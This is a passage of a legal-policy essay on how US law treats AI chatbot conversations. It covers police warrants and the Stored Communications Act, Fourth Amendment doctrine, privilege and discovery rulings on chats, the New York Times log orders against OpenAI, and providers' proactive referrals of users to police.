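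To cover general assistants, California would have to change the "primary purpose" test in its Reader Privacy Act. It could extend the act to any service that answers users' questions in ordinary language, and protect all the chats that the service stores. A narrower amendment, limited to questions about books, would again require somebody to sort the chats, and the man's question about his house might lose protection merely because he did not mention the book. The broader version is therefore better, even though it would also protect a great deal that has nothing to do with reading.

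The amended Act should also forbid companies from sharing chats with advertisers without separate consent, and require them to delete chats that are no longer needed. If users could sue over missed deletions, minimum damages of $2,500 per user could ruin a company over a software fault that exposed nobody's chats. It would be more sensible to let the state's attorney general enforce deletion and allow private lawsuits only for actual disclosures.

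State law alone cannot determine when police may obtain stored chats, because that also depends on the Fourth Amendment and the federal Stored Communications Act.

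## Police demands for chat records

Two federal laws limit how American police obtain stored chats. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 determines what companies that carry or store people's messages must hand over, and what kind of legal demand police need to get it. Judges have only begun to apply either law to AI assistants.

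### What each kind of demand obtains

Suppose a man has died after drinking antifreeze, and detectives suspect his business partner, who uses an AI assistant. Pfefferkorn explains in the lecture slides *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (2026) that the type of legal demand the detectives need depends on what they want to know.

| Demand | What police need | What the provider must hand over |
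|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge approves it beforehand | The user's name, address, IP addresses and login history |
| Court order | Specific facts that give a judge reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material | Other records about the account, but not what anyone wrote |
| Search warrant | Probable cause and a specific description of the records | Stored prompts, answers and files |
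| Wiretap order | A stricter showing than for a warrant | Messages as the user sends them |

The detectives could use a subpoena to confirm that the partner had an account and had logged in on the night of the death, but they would need a warrant to find out whether he had asked about antifreeze. The subject line of an email counts as content, so the title an app gives a chat presumably does too. Otherwise, the detectives could subpoena a list of titles and learn most of what they wanted to know.

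On some readings, the Act's warrant rule does not cover messages that are more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened (Pell and Salgado, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, 2026). A federal appeals court closed much of this gap for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). It ruled that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails a company stores for them, and that the Act is unconstitutional where it lets police read those emails without a warrant. The ruling binds courts in only four states, but technology companies elsewhere commonly insist on a warrant too.

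Police who use a warrant need not tell the partner, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell him. He could sue a provider that broke the Act, but the provider would have a defence if it had relied in good faith on a warrant. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's account of a 2026 conference panel, points out that the Act does not let him keep improperly obtained chats out of his trial. He would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment for that.

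### Whether the Act covers AI providers

Congress wrote the Act for two kinds of company. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. No court has settled whether an AI provider fits either category.

Pell and Salgado argue that a prompt is a communication even though it has no human recipient, because Congress defined the term broadly enough to include data that people upload to store or process for their own use. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries and entries in online forms as content. Pfefferkorn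 concludes that prompts and answers are both content and that police need a warrant to get them.

Pfefferkorn also notes that a federal agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in Maine cited the Act's disclosure rules, which suggests the government agrees with her. But she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application for emails.

The panel that Perkins Coie describes agreed that many chatbots probably fall under the Act, but warned that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. The rule for remote computing services poses a real difficulty because it protects content only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and is not allowed to access it for other services. A provider whose terms let it train models on chats, or use them to choose advertisements, may fail that test. A judge could avoid the problem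 by treating the provider as a communication service instead.

If the Act did not apply, a prosecutor could try to get the partner's chats with a subpoena, and the Act would not stop the provider from handing them over voluntarily. Pell and Salgado would remove the doubt by defining "processing services" and requiring a warrant for all content. But coverage also has a drawback for users, because the same two definitions shape Section 702, the law under which American agencies collect foreigners' communications from companies (Pervaiz, 2026).

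### From bank records to location records

If the Act did not apply, a court would have to decide what the Constitution requires. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not protect the privacy of a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it ruled the same way on the phone numbers a man had dialled. Under this third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for some information they give to a company. A broad reading of the doctrine would cover everything people type into a chatbot.

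The Supreme Court first narrowed the third-party doctrine for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from wireless companies without a warrant, and the Court ruled that obtaining seven days of them was a search. It declined to apply the doctrine because such records reveal far more than cheques do, and because people do not really choose to share them, since a phone generates them whenever it connects to the network.

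The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided 6–3 on 29 June, went further. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, police had no suspect and obtained a geofence warrant. It required Google to search its users' stored locations for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then further location data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

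The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from a company, even if the history covers only two hours. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, said that people do not share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location history to a personal journal that the user consults and can edit. Users reasonably regard it as their own, like their emails, documents and photographs on Google's servers.

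The justices left the validity of the warrant to a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether police had probable cause and a specific enough description at each of the three stages. That court may also reconsider whether prosecutors can use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, because the officers relied on it in good faith. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will lose on that point.

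Justice Alito's dissent complained that nobody could now tell which records require a warrant. He asked about Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google searches, all of which he thought "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine". He imagined a travel agency that keeps a detailed record of a client's trips, under a contract that lets it use the record for its business and advertising. He argued that a nineteenth-century grand jury could have demanded that record and the client would have had no constitutional objection. An AI provider that trains on chats and uses them to personalise advertisements is a lot like this agency.

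### How far *Chatrie* reaches prompts

*Chatrie* concerns location data, so *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defence lawyers to combine it with *Warshak*, which protects the content of stored messages. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will protect data more readily the more users treat it as their own or the more it reveals about them. Both factors favour protecting chats, which users tend to treat as their own and which can reveal a lot about them.

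The government's best reply is probably that users share their prompts. Kagan described sharing in the normal sense as "wanting a third party to see or use it", and the business partner wanted the provider's software to use his question. Unlike an email company, which only carries a message to someone else, an AI provider produces the reply. But wanting a program to answer him is different from wanting the company's staff to know what he had asked. Google's apps also used location history to give people recommendations, so *Chatrie* would have protected very little if wanting a machine to process data counted as sharing it.

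According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Judge Sidney Stein held in a civil case in January 2026, before the ruling, that ChatGPT users had weaker privacy interests than people on a wiretapped phone call because they had voluntarily given their words to the company. That reasoning would be harder to defend in a criminal case now.

Justice Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for a different reason. He asked whether the data was Chatrie's property, and noted that Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. Under this approach, a provider's terms of service could strengthen or weaken its users' constitutional rights. The product's design could also matter. The panel that Perkins Coie describes warned that a judge might find a chat less private if it passes through several outside plug-ins or AI agents, because more companies have access to it.

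As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories (*Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). After *Chatrie*, a court would probably say that they do. Such a ruling would change little in practice for a known suspect, because investigators already seem to get warrants.

### The Maine, xAI and Kim warrants

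The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from an investigation into dark-web sites that distributed child sexual abuse material. An undercover agent had been chatting with a man who ran the sites, but investigators could not identify him. The man told the agent that he used ChatGPT and repeated some of his exchanges with it. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek.

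In September 2025 investigators obtained a warrant for the records of a ChatGPT account, which it described by two prompts and the answers to them. The prompts had nothing to do with the crime under investigation, but they could identify the man who wrote them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant demanded his names, login details, session histories and IP addresses for April 2025. Forbes, which found the case after a court in Maine unsealed it, reported that the warrant also sought details of his other conversations. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, and that the government arrested a suspect.

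She considers the warrant properly limited. The application had five pages on the answers alone, and hardly anyone else could have received the same long text.

The FBI used a more conventional warrant to get chat records from xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok. It was investigating a stalker who had sent harassing messages and made false reports to bring armed police to people's homes. Agents searched a suspect's home, and he admitted in an interview that he used AI. His laptop's browser history led them to Grok, and xAI gave them his prompts. The warrant is still sealed, so the law it cited isn't public.

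In *United States v. Kim*, the user learned of the demand in time to object. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, faces charges of defrauding investors. On 15 June 2026 his lawyers asked a Manhattan judge to block a demand to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reports that they argued the demand was too broad and had the wrong dates, and that the chats would reveal his discussions with his lawyers. Lee calls the demand a subpoena, but the judge calls it a warrant in the order.

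Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered the motion. She then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. Another Manhattan judge had already ruled, in *United States v. Heppner*, that a defendant's chats with Claude were not privileged. Kim lost, but he had a chance to argue before the government read anything, which the Act does not guarantee to users.

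### Reverse warrants

The Maine warrant was a reverse warrant, because investigators started with a prompt and sought to identify the user who had entered it. Police have used reverse warrants for Google searches for years, and state courts disagree about them.

Denver police investigating an arson that had killed five people used a keyword warrant to make Google look for anyone who had searched for nine versions of the house's address during a 15-day period. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution. It required judges to examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of expression, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a keyword warrant that had helped convict a man of rape, but its justices could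 not agree on whether he had any privacy interest in his searches or whether police had probable cause, according to *Reverse Keyword Warrants Face Privacy Tests* (2026).

That disagreement came before *Chatrie*, which makes it harder to argue that online searches have no constitutional protection. *Chatrie* does not settle whether a judge may authorise a search of everyone's records to find one person. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. Chatrie's lawyers made the same argument about the first stage of the Virginia search.

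Suppose the detectives in the antifreeze case have no suspect and ask a provider to name everyone who asked how antifreeze poisons people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI received the Maine warrant. If one in 100,000 asked such a question in the relevant month, the provider would return 8,000 names. The list would include worried dog owners, parents, mechanics and crime novelists, and at least 7,999 of the people on it would be innocent. The same search in a metropolitan area with 400,000 users would return about four people. At least three would be innocent, but officers could check all four without much intrusion.

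A search for an exact sentence is also safer than a search for a subject. People rarely phrase long questions identically, so police looking for a subject would want software that finds similar meanings. The provider would then have to decide how similar a question must be to count as a match, and a slightly looser threshold could add thousands of people to the results.

Innocent people may get into trouble because of the subject they searched for. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there on the eve of the Capitol riot. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports that Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the case but fought this one in secret, calling it "grossly overbroad". Google argued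 that the government would be scrutinising innocent people because of politically oriented searches.

### What providers promise

OpenAI's published policy is to disclose what users wrote only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI's policy is vaguer. The company asks for appropriate legal process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves unclear whether it would release prompts on a subpoena alone. EFF praises OpenAI for explicitly acknowledging the warrant requirement and thinks Anthropic should be more precise.

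OpenAI also requires that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The Maine warrant arguably met this condition because its prompts and answers pointed to one person, but a demand to identify everyone who asked about antifreeze would not. The condition is only a company policy, however, and Pfefferkorn points out that a provider able to find one account from a prompt could probably list many.

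The EFF asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish regular counts of the demands they receive. OpenAI publishes counts, and reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. But its reports were only a page long, and in October 2025 Pfefferkorn was still asking whether the company had ever fought a gag order that stopped it from warning a user.

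Seventy-one requests is very few for a service of that size, but the number could rise fast. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The warrants stopped being useful for getting location history only after Google moved that data onto users' devices. A company's willingness to object can also limit what police obtain. According to Justice Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie*, police first asked for further data and account details on all 19 phones, and they narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

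### The investigators' case

Police tend to use reverse warrants when other methods have failed. Fine Day Radio's *Courts Debate Privacy as Police Use Google Searches to Catch Criminals* mentions bombings in Texas and the murder of a Brazilian politician. In the Denver arson, Seymour's lawyers said police would not have identified him without the keyword search. The Maine investigators had only a username. Without such searches, some victims would never see anyone charged.

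Chats can also show what a known suspect was thinking. In a prosecution over the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government alleges that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Prosecutors may see an attempt to prepare an excuse, while a defence lawyer could say that the question describes an accident. The question is relevant evidence under either reading.

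Prosecutors can add that judges already refuse weak warrant applications. In February 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota rejected a warrant for the names of all a journalist's YouTube subscribers because it lacked probable cause. Prosecutors can also argue that if police had to warn suspects first, some would destroy evidence or threaten witnesses.

### What a bookshop's standard would add

Libraries hand over reader records under a valid court order, so applying the basic library norm to chat records would add little protection beyond a warrant requirement. The Colorado Supreme Court's decision in favor of the Tattered Cover bookshop and California's Reader Privacy Act offer stricter models.

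An ordinary warrant requires probable cause, but police don't have to show that they lack other ways to solve the crime. Under the bookshop standard, the detectives would have to explain why they need the partner's chats when they could check his antifreeze purchases, his messages and his fingerprints on the glass. The FBI would likewise have had to explain what xAI's records could add to the laptop and interview it already had. It might well have had an answer, for instance that the laptop showed visits to Grok but not the prompts.

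The Colorado justices worried most about police who want a record because of what the person was reading. The Maine investigators wanted to identify the man who had asked about Sherlock Holmes, and the subject of his question did not matter to them. Their demand for his identity should therefore pass the stricter test easily, especially given the crime. A judge applying the bookshop standard would ask for a separate reason to read his other conversations, and might release the name first and require a second application for the rest.

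If police already have a suspect, the judge could limit the warrant by date and subject. The antifreeze detectives might get chats about poison, the victim or the business from the month before the death, but not a year of questions about the partner's health and marriage. Somebody would have to sort the chats, and a provider's software could miss a coded reference, so a court-appointed reviewer with no part in the investigation would be better, though slower and more expensive.

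The largest change would be a hearing before disclosure. Pell and Salgado's proposed reform would notify users, give providers a clearer right to object, and let courts exclude evidence obtained in breach of the Act's main rules. At present, even a provider that objects may not get a hearing before disclosure. In February 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google could not challenge a warrant to identify its users until it had complied.

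Suspects are less likely to succeed in destroying chats than papers in a desk, because police can order a provider to preserve a copy for 90 days while they seek a warrant. A suspect who learned of the demand could delete his own copy but not the provider's. He might still flee or threaten a witness, so a judge should be able to delay notifying him when police give specific grounds for that fear. Until he is notified, the provider or a court-appointed lawyer could argue on his behalf.

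The requirement to show a need for a specific record would rule out most reverse warrants that search by subject. It would still allow a search for wording so distinctive that it almost certainly belongs to one person. If such a search matched more people than expected, police should have to return to the judge before learning any names. That would meet Justice Jackson's main objection to the Virginia warrant, which let the officers themselves choose whose data to examine next.

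Courts could easily hold a hearing for each of 71 requests in six months. With thousands of requests, they might have to hold hearings only when police demand to read chats, and let police use an ordinary warrant to identify the author of a near-unique prompt.

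## Chats in lawsuits and the proposal for a legal privilege

Many of the chats that reach a court come from the user's own phone or laptop rather than from police demands to providers. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers says in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) that most people agree when police ask to look through their phones. The Missouri student who had damaged 17 cars let officers search his phone, and they arrested him over what he had typed into ChatGPT.

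In civil lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. According to *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), a guide by the law firm Williams Mullen, discovery may cover chats if they are relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. For example, when a teenager known as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health, defence lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the court record. In one, he asked what his father had meant by saying that he would get a million-dollar settlement.

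Discovery can also expose misconduct. A Michigan tyre salesman being sued by his former employer asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. The employer found the question after the salesman's lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices. In August 2026 the judge ordered the salesman to pay some of the employer's legal fees. In Delaware, a judge found that the chief executive of a gaming company had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement (Felz and Seremetis, 2026, *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*).

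A party can also seek records from the provider, by subpoenaing one person's account or requesting a court order that covers millions of chats.

The Washington Post's count of 12 cases in two years, published in August 2026, covers only chats cited in public records and local news. Waldvogel and De Vynck point out that police and civil parties don't have to present in court everything they collect. The true number is probably much higher. OpenAI alone disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025.

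### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, which went bankrupt in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to help with his defence. He typed in information, including things his lawyers had told him, and prepared reports on defence strategy and on the factual and legal arguments he might make. He later shared the contents with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude.

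FBI agents searched his home with a warrant when they arrested him that November. The papers and devices they took included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge ruled on the claim.

Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled for the prosecutors. He believed he was the first judge in the country to decide the question. Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that both intend to keep confidential, do keep confidential, and make for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these requirements, and probably all three:

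- Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff said that this alone defeated the claim.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to others, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.
- Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff considered this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had done it in order to talk to them. If they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an outside expert working for a lawyer sometimes does. But he had acted on his own, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

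Heppner did not make the documents privileged by showing them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff added that if he had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, Heppner had given up the privilege for that advice by sharing it with Anthropic.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the documents without instructions from his lawyers, and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time, although they later influenced it.

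A stricter privacy policy would not have saved Heppner's claim, which failed once Rakoff found that Claude was not a lawyer. But Heppner did lose one argument because of the policy. Clients can sometimes keep private notes written for their lawyers out of evidence, but Rakoff found that Heppner's chats were different because Heppner had, in effect, first shared his notes with a third party. A defendant who ran a model entirely on his own laptop would have a better argument on this point.

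The ruling decided only whether prosecutors could read the documents. According to EDRM's *A.I. Documents Deemed Not Privileged*, Rakoff suggested at the hearing that using them at trial could cause problems. A jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May 2026. The court postponed his October sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

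### Civil courts and work product

Several judges in civil cases have since given chats more protection, though as work product rather than as conversations with a lawyer. The federal civil rule protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative", so the rule is easier to apply to people who prepare their own cases.

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes the judge's reasoning that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons". He thought that if uploading something to such a tool gave up its protection, hardly any modern way of drafting documents would be safe.

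Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) discussed privacy more fully in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, in which Archie Morgan, representing himself, was suing a former employer for discrimination. She ruled that people do not lose all privacy in their chats because a company stores them, any more than Gmail users lose it in their email. Work-product protection normally ends only when someone discloses material to an opponent or makes it much more likely that an opponent will get it, and typing material into a chatbot does neither. But she made Morgan name any AI tool he had used with his opponent's confidential documents, and barred him from putting those documents into mainstream chatbots.

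She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because he had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas Morgan represented himself. The second distinction does not explain a June 2026 decision by the Texas Business Court in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, where the party using ChatGPT had lawyers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately, ruled that the party had not given up protection by sharing information with ChatGPT, and expressly disagreed with Rakoff. Dorfman still ordered the party to release pages that were not genuine preparation for the case and to list every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT, according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

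The next day, a New York judge, Justice Fischer (2026), cancelled a subpoena to the provider, OpenAI, in *Assini v Hayward*, finding Dominguez Braswell's reasoning persuasive. The plaintiffs in a business dispute had asked for the prompts that their opponent, John Recchio, had used to draft his court filings, along with any that mentioned them or the case. Fischer did not discuss the Stored Communications Act, which courts have read as stopping email companies from releasing the contents of messages on a civil subpoena. If that Act covers AI providers, OpenAI could have refused anyway.

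These rulings do not allow people to withhold every chat about a case. In October 2026 a federal court in Florida rejected a defendant's attempt to do so and required evidence that each document had been prepared for litigation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). In Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert witness had used to select documents, because opponents are entitled to test an expert's methods. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* reports that the order is on hold while the district court considers an objection.

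Work product therefore protects Recchio's drafts, but not R.K.C.'s question about his father or a woman's question about a lump in her breast, because neither person was preparing for a lawsuit. In New York, an opponent can still get the drafts by showing that it substantially needs them and cannot get the equivalent another way without undue hardship.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

The *New York Times* and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They allege that the company trained ChatGPT on their articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. Users' chats could show how often this happens, but OpenAI was deleting some of them.

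On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would have otherwise been ...", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, whose owners had nothing to do with the lawsuit. If a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from her history, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. OpenAI objected that this harmed users' privacy. Law360 reports that Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless kept the order in force that June.

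The parties discussed the deletions in several settlement conferences. In October 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved. For more than four months, users could not rely on the delete button. If a publisher sued a library and the court issued a similar order, the library would have to keep each borrower's name after the book was returned.

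The newspapers also wanted to read chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. They were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and did not include chats from business, education or API customers. (The API lets other companies build ChatGPT's models into their own products.)

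OpenAI proposed instead to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected this on 5 January 2026 and upheld Wang's orders. A search might have exposed fewer people, but it would have given OpenAI a large part in choosing the evidence against it and could not have shown how rare copying was among chats in general. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang also wanted the logs because OpenAI had accused the *Times* of manipulating evidence, and the chats could help to test that accusation.

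Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample probably included no more than one in a thousand. Even at that rate, someone with 500 chats in the period had about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them was included. Wang thought the removal of names and the court's limits on who could see the chats protected users adequately. These measures protect users from casual exposure, but the details in a chat can still identify its author. Recchio could object to the subpoena for his account because he was a party to the case, whereas the users in the sample had no opportunity to object.

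Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that conversations with AI need the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers, because people increasingly ask AI the same sensitive questions. The Nation (2025) warned that when young people use ChatGPT in place of a therapist, a court order could make what they tell it available as evidence.

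The best precedent for Altman's argument is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy, including sessions with licensed social workers. The justices reasoned that patients who feared exposure would not speak frankly. Refusing the privilege would therefore gain the courts little, because much of the evidence would never exist. They also noted that many people who see social workers cannot afford a psychiatrist. By the same reasoning, somebody who confides in a chatbot because therapy costs $200 should not lose the protection that a richer person gets.

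But people already confide in chatbots without a privilege. The Missouri student asked ChatGPT whether anyone could find out what he had done. Such chats give courts evidence, at least until users become more cautious, and a privilege would remove it. A privilege would also need exceptions. Attorney-client privilege does not protect a client who asks a lawyer for help with fraud or destroying evidence, and a judge applying that exception to chats would often have to read them first.

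A more basic objection is that AI providers have no professional duties to their users. Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and faces discipline for breaking them. Legislators could impose such duties on providers in exchange for a privilege, but until they do, Altman's comparison with doctors is weak. Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to find chats privileged without new regulation.

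OpenAI would also benefit from the rule its chief executive wants. A strong version of the privilege might have kept the sample of 20 million chats from the newspapers, because nobody could have asked all the users to waive it. Families of people killed in shootings in Canada and Florida are suing OpenAI over its failure to prevent them. If a gunman could keep his chats secret, the families might never learn what ChatGPT had told him. Altman may still be right about patients and clients, but any statute should at least forbid a provider from invoking its users' privilege in its own defence.

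### Matching the protection to the chat

A privilege applies only when someone seeks evidence. It would not by itself stop a provider from keeping a chat for years, showing it to staff or using it to choose advertisements. Library confidentiality covers all three, but a valid court order can override it. For most questions, including the one about the lump, the library model fits better, provided that judges require a specific need and give the user a chance to object.

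R.K.C.'s case shows how that could work in a civil lawsuit. A judge could have read his chats privately, as Dorfman did in Texas, and kept unrelated conversations from the other side. The judge could have released the question about the settlement, because it might bear on R.K.C.'s reasons for suing, but kept it out of the public file. A therapist's privilege might have helped him less than it seems, because American courts commonly let defendants see therapy records when a plaintiff sues over his own mental health.

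Chats used to prepare a legal case deserve the stronger protection that civil courts have begun to give them, document by document. It is hard to see why a company fighting over a contract should have more of this protection than a person facing prison. Until an appeals court addresses this difference, defence lawyers may be able to reduce the risk of disclosure by directing a client's use of AI, though Rakoff said only that this "might arguably" work.

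Conversations that take the place of therapy have the best claim to a new privilege. Legislators could attach it to services that put a licensed clinician in charge, do not train on the conversations or use them for advertising, and tell users about the exceptions to the privilege. General-purpose assistants would not qualify, and many people would go on confiding in them, often in the same chat as everyday requests. The library model would still protect those people, but a court could order disclosure of their chats where a therapist might be able to refuse.

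When the provider is the defendant, courts need some access to chats, but they can demand much less than Wang did in May 2025. She could have ordered OpenAI to save a random 1 per cent of deleted chats, about ten times the rate at which the newspapers later sampled the logs. The other 99 per cent of users' deletions would still have taken effect.

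## When providers report users to the police unasked

A provider that notices signs of danger or crime in a user's private conversation with an assistant can also give the user's words to the police without being asked. Cheon and colleagues call this proactive referral. When police serve a warrant, they already suspect someone or are investigating a known crime, but in a proactive referral the provider is the first to suspect anything.

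The definition excludes reports that begin with a public post or a tip from another user, because in those cases someone outside the company has already seen the words. It also excludes alerts to a parent, a friend or a crisis service. A model that contacted the police without involving the company's staff would raise further questions.

### From the chat to the courtroom

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he has bought a gun and will shoot his landlord on Friday. Cheon and colleagues divide what may happen into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use.

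OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the middle stages. Software scans what users write and do, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of blocked material. If it flags the man's message, a trained employee reads it with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in his behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff rate the danger using "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

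The man's words serve a different purpose at each step. He wrote them to get an answer, the software searches them for signs of danger, and an employee reads them to decide whether to report him. The police want to use them to protect the landlord, and a prosecutor may later want to use them to punish the man. Cheon and colleagues, applying Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, argue that each step needs its own justification. Even if it was right to report him because doing so might prevent a shooting, that reason does not by itself justify prosecuting him for what he typed.

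### The emergency exception and the duty to report child abuse

The Stored Communications Act generally bars the companies it covers from volunteering the contents of users' messages to the government. Its emergency exception lets a company do so if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company may pass on only communications that relate to the emergency.

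The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so an employee who read the threat against the landlord and did nothing would not breach the Act.

Companies may also disclose messages to protect their own rights or property, or when they inadvertently find apparent evidence of a crime. A provider whose software looks for threats would have trouble arguing that it found one inadvertently.

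Federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. The center reviews the reports and sends them to the police. These reports may identify both the user and the child and include the material itself, according to OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025.

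A similar duty to report threats would be much harder to apply. Reviewers can usually recognise an abusive image, but the sentence about the landlord could be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel. Even in the existing system, research cited by Cheon and colleagues found poor-quality reports and overloaded police.

### Tumbler Ridge

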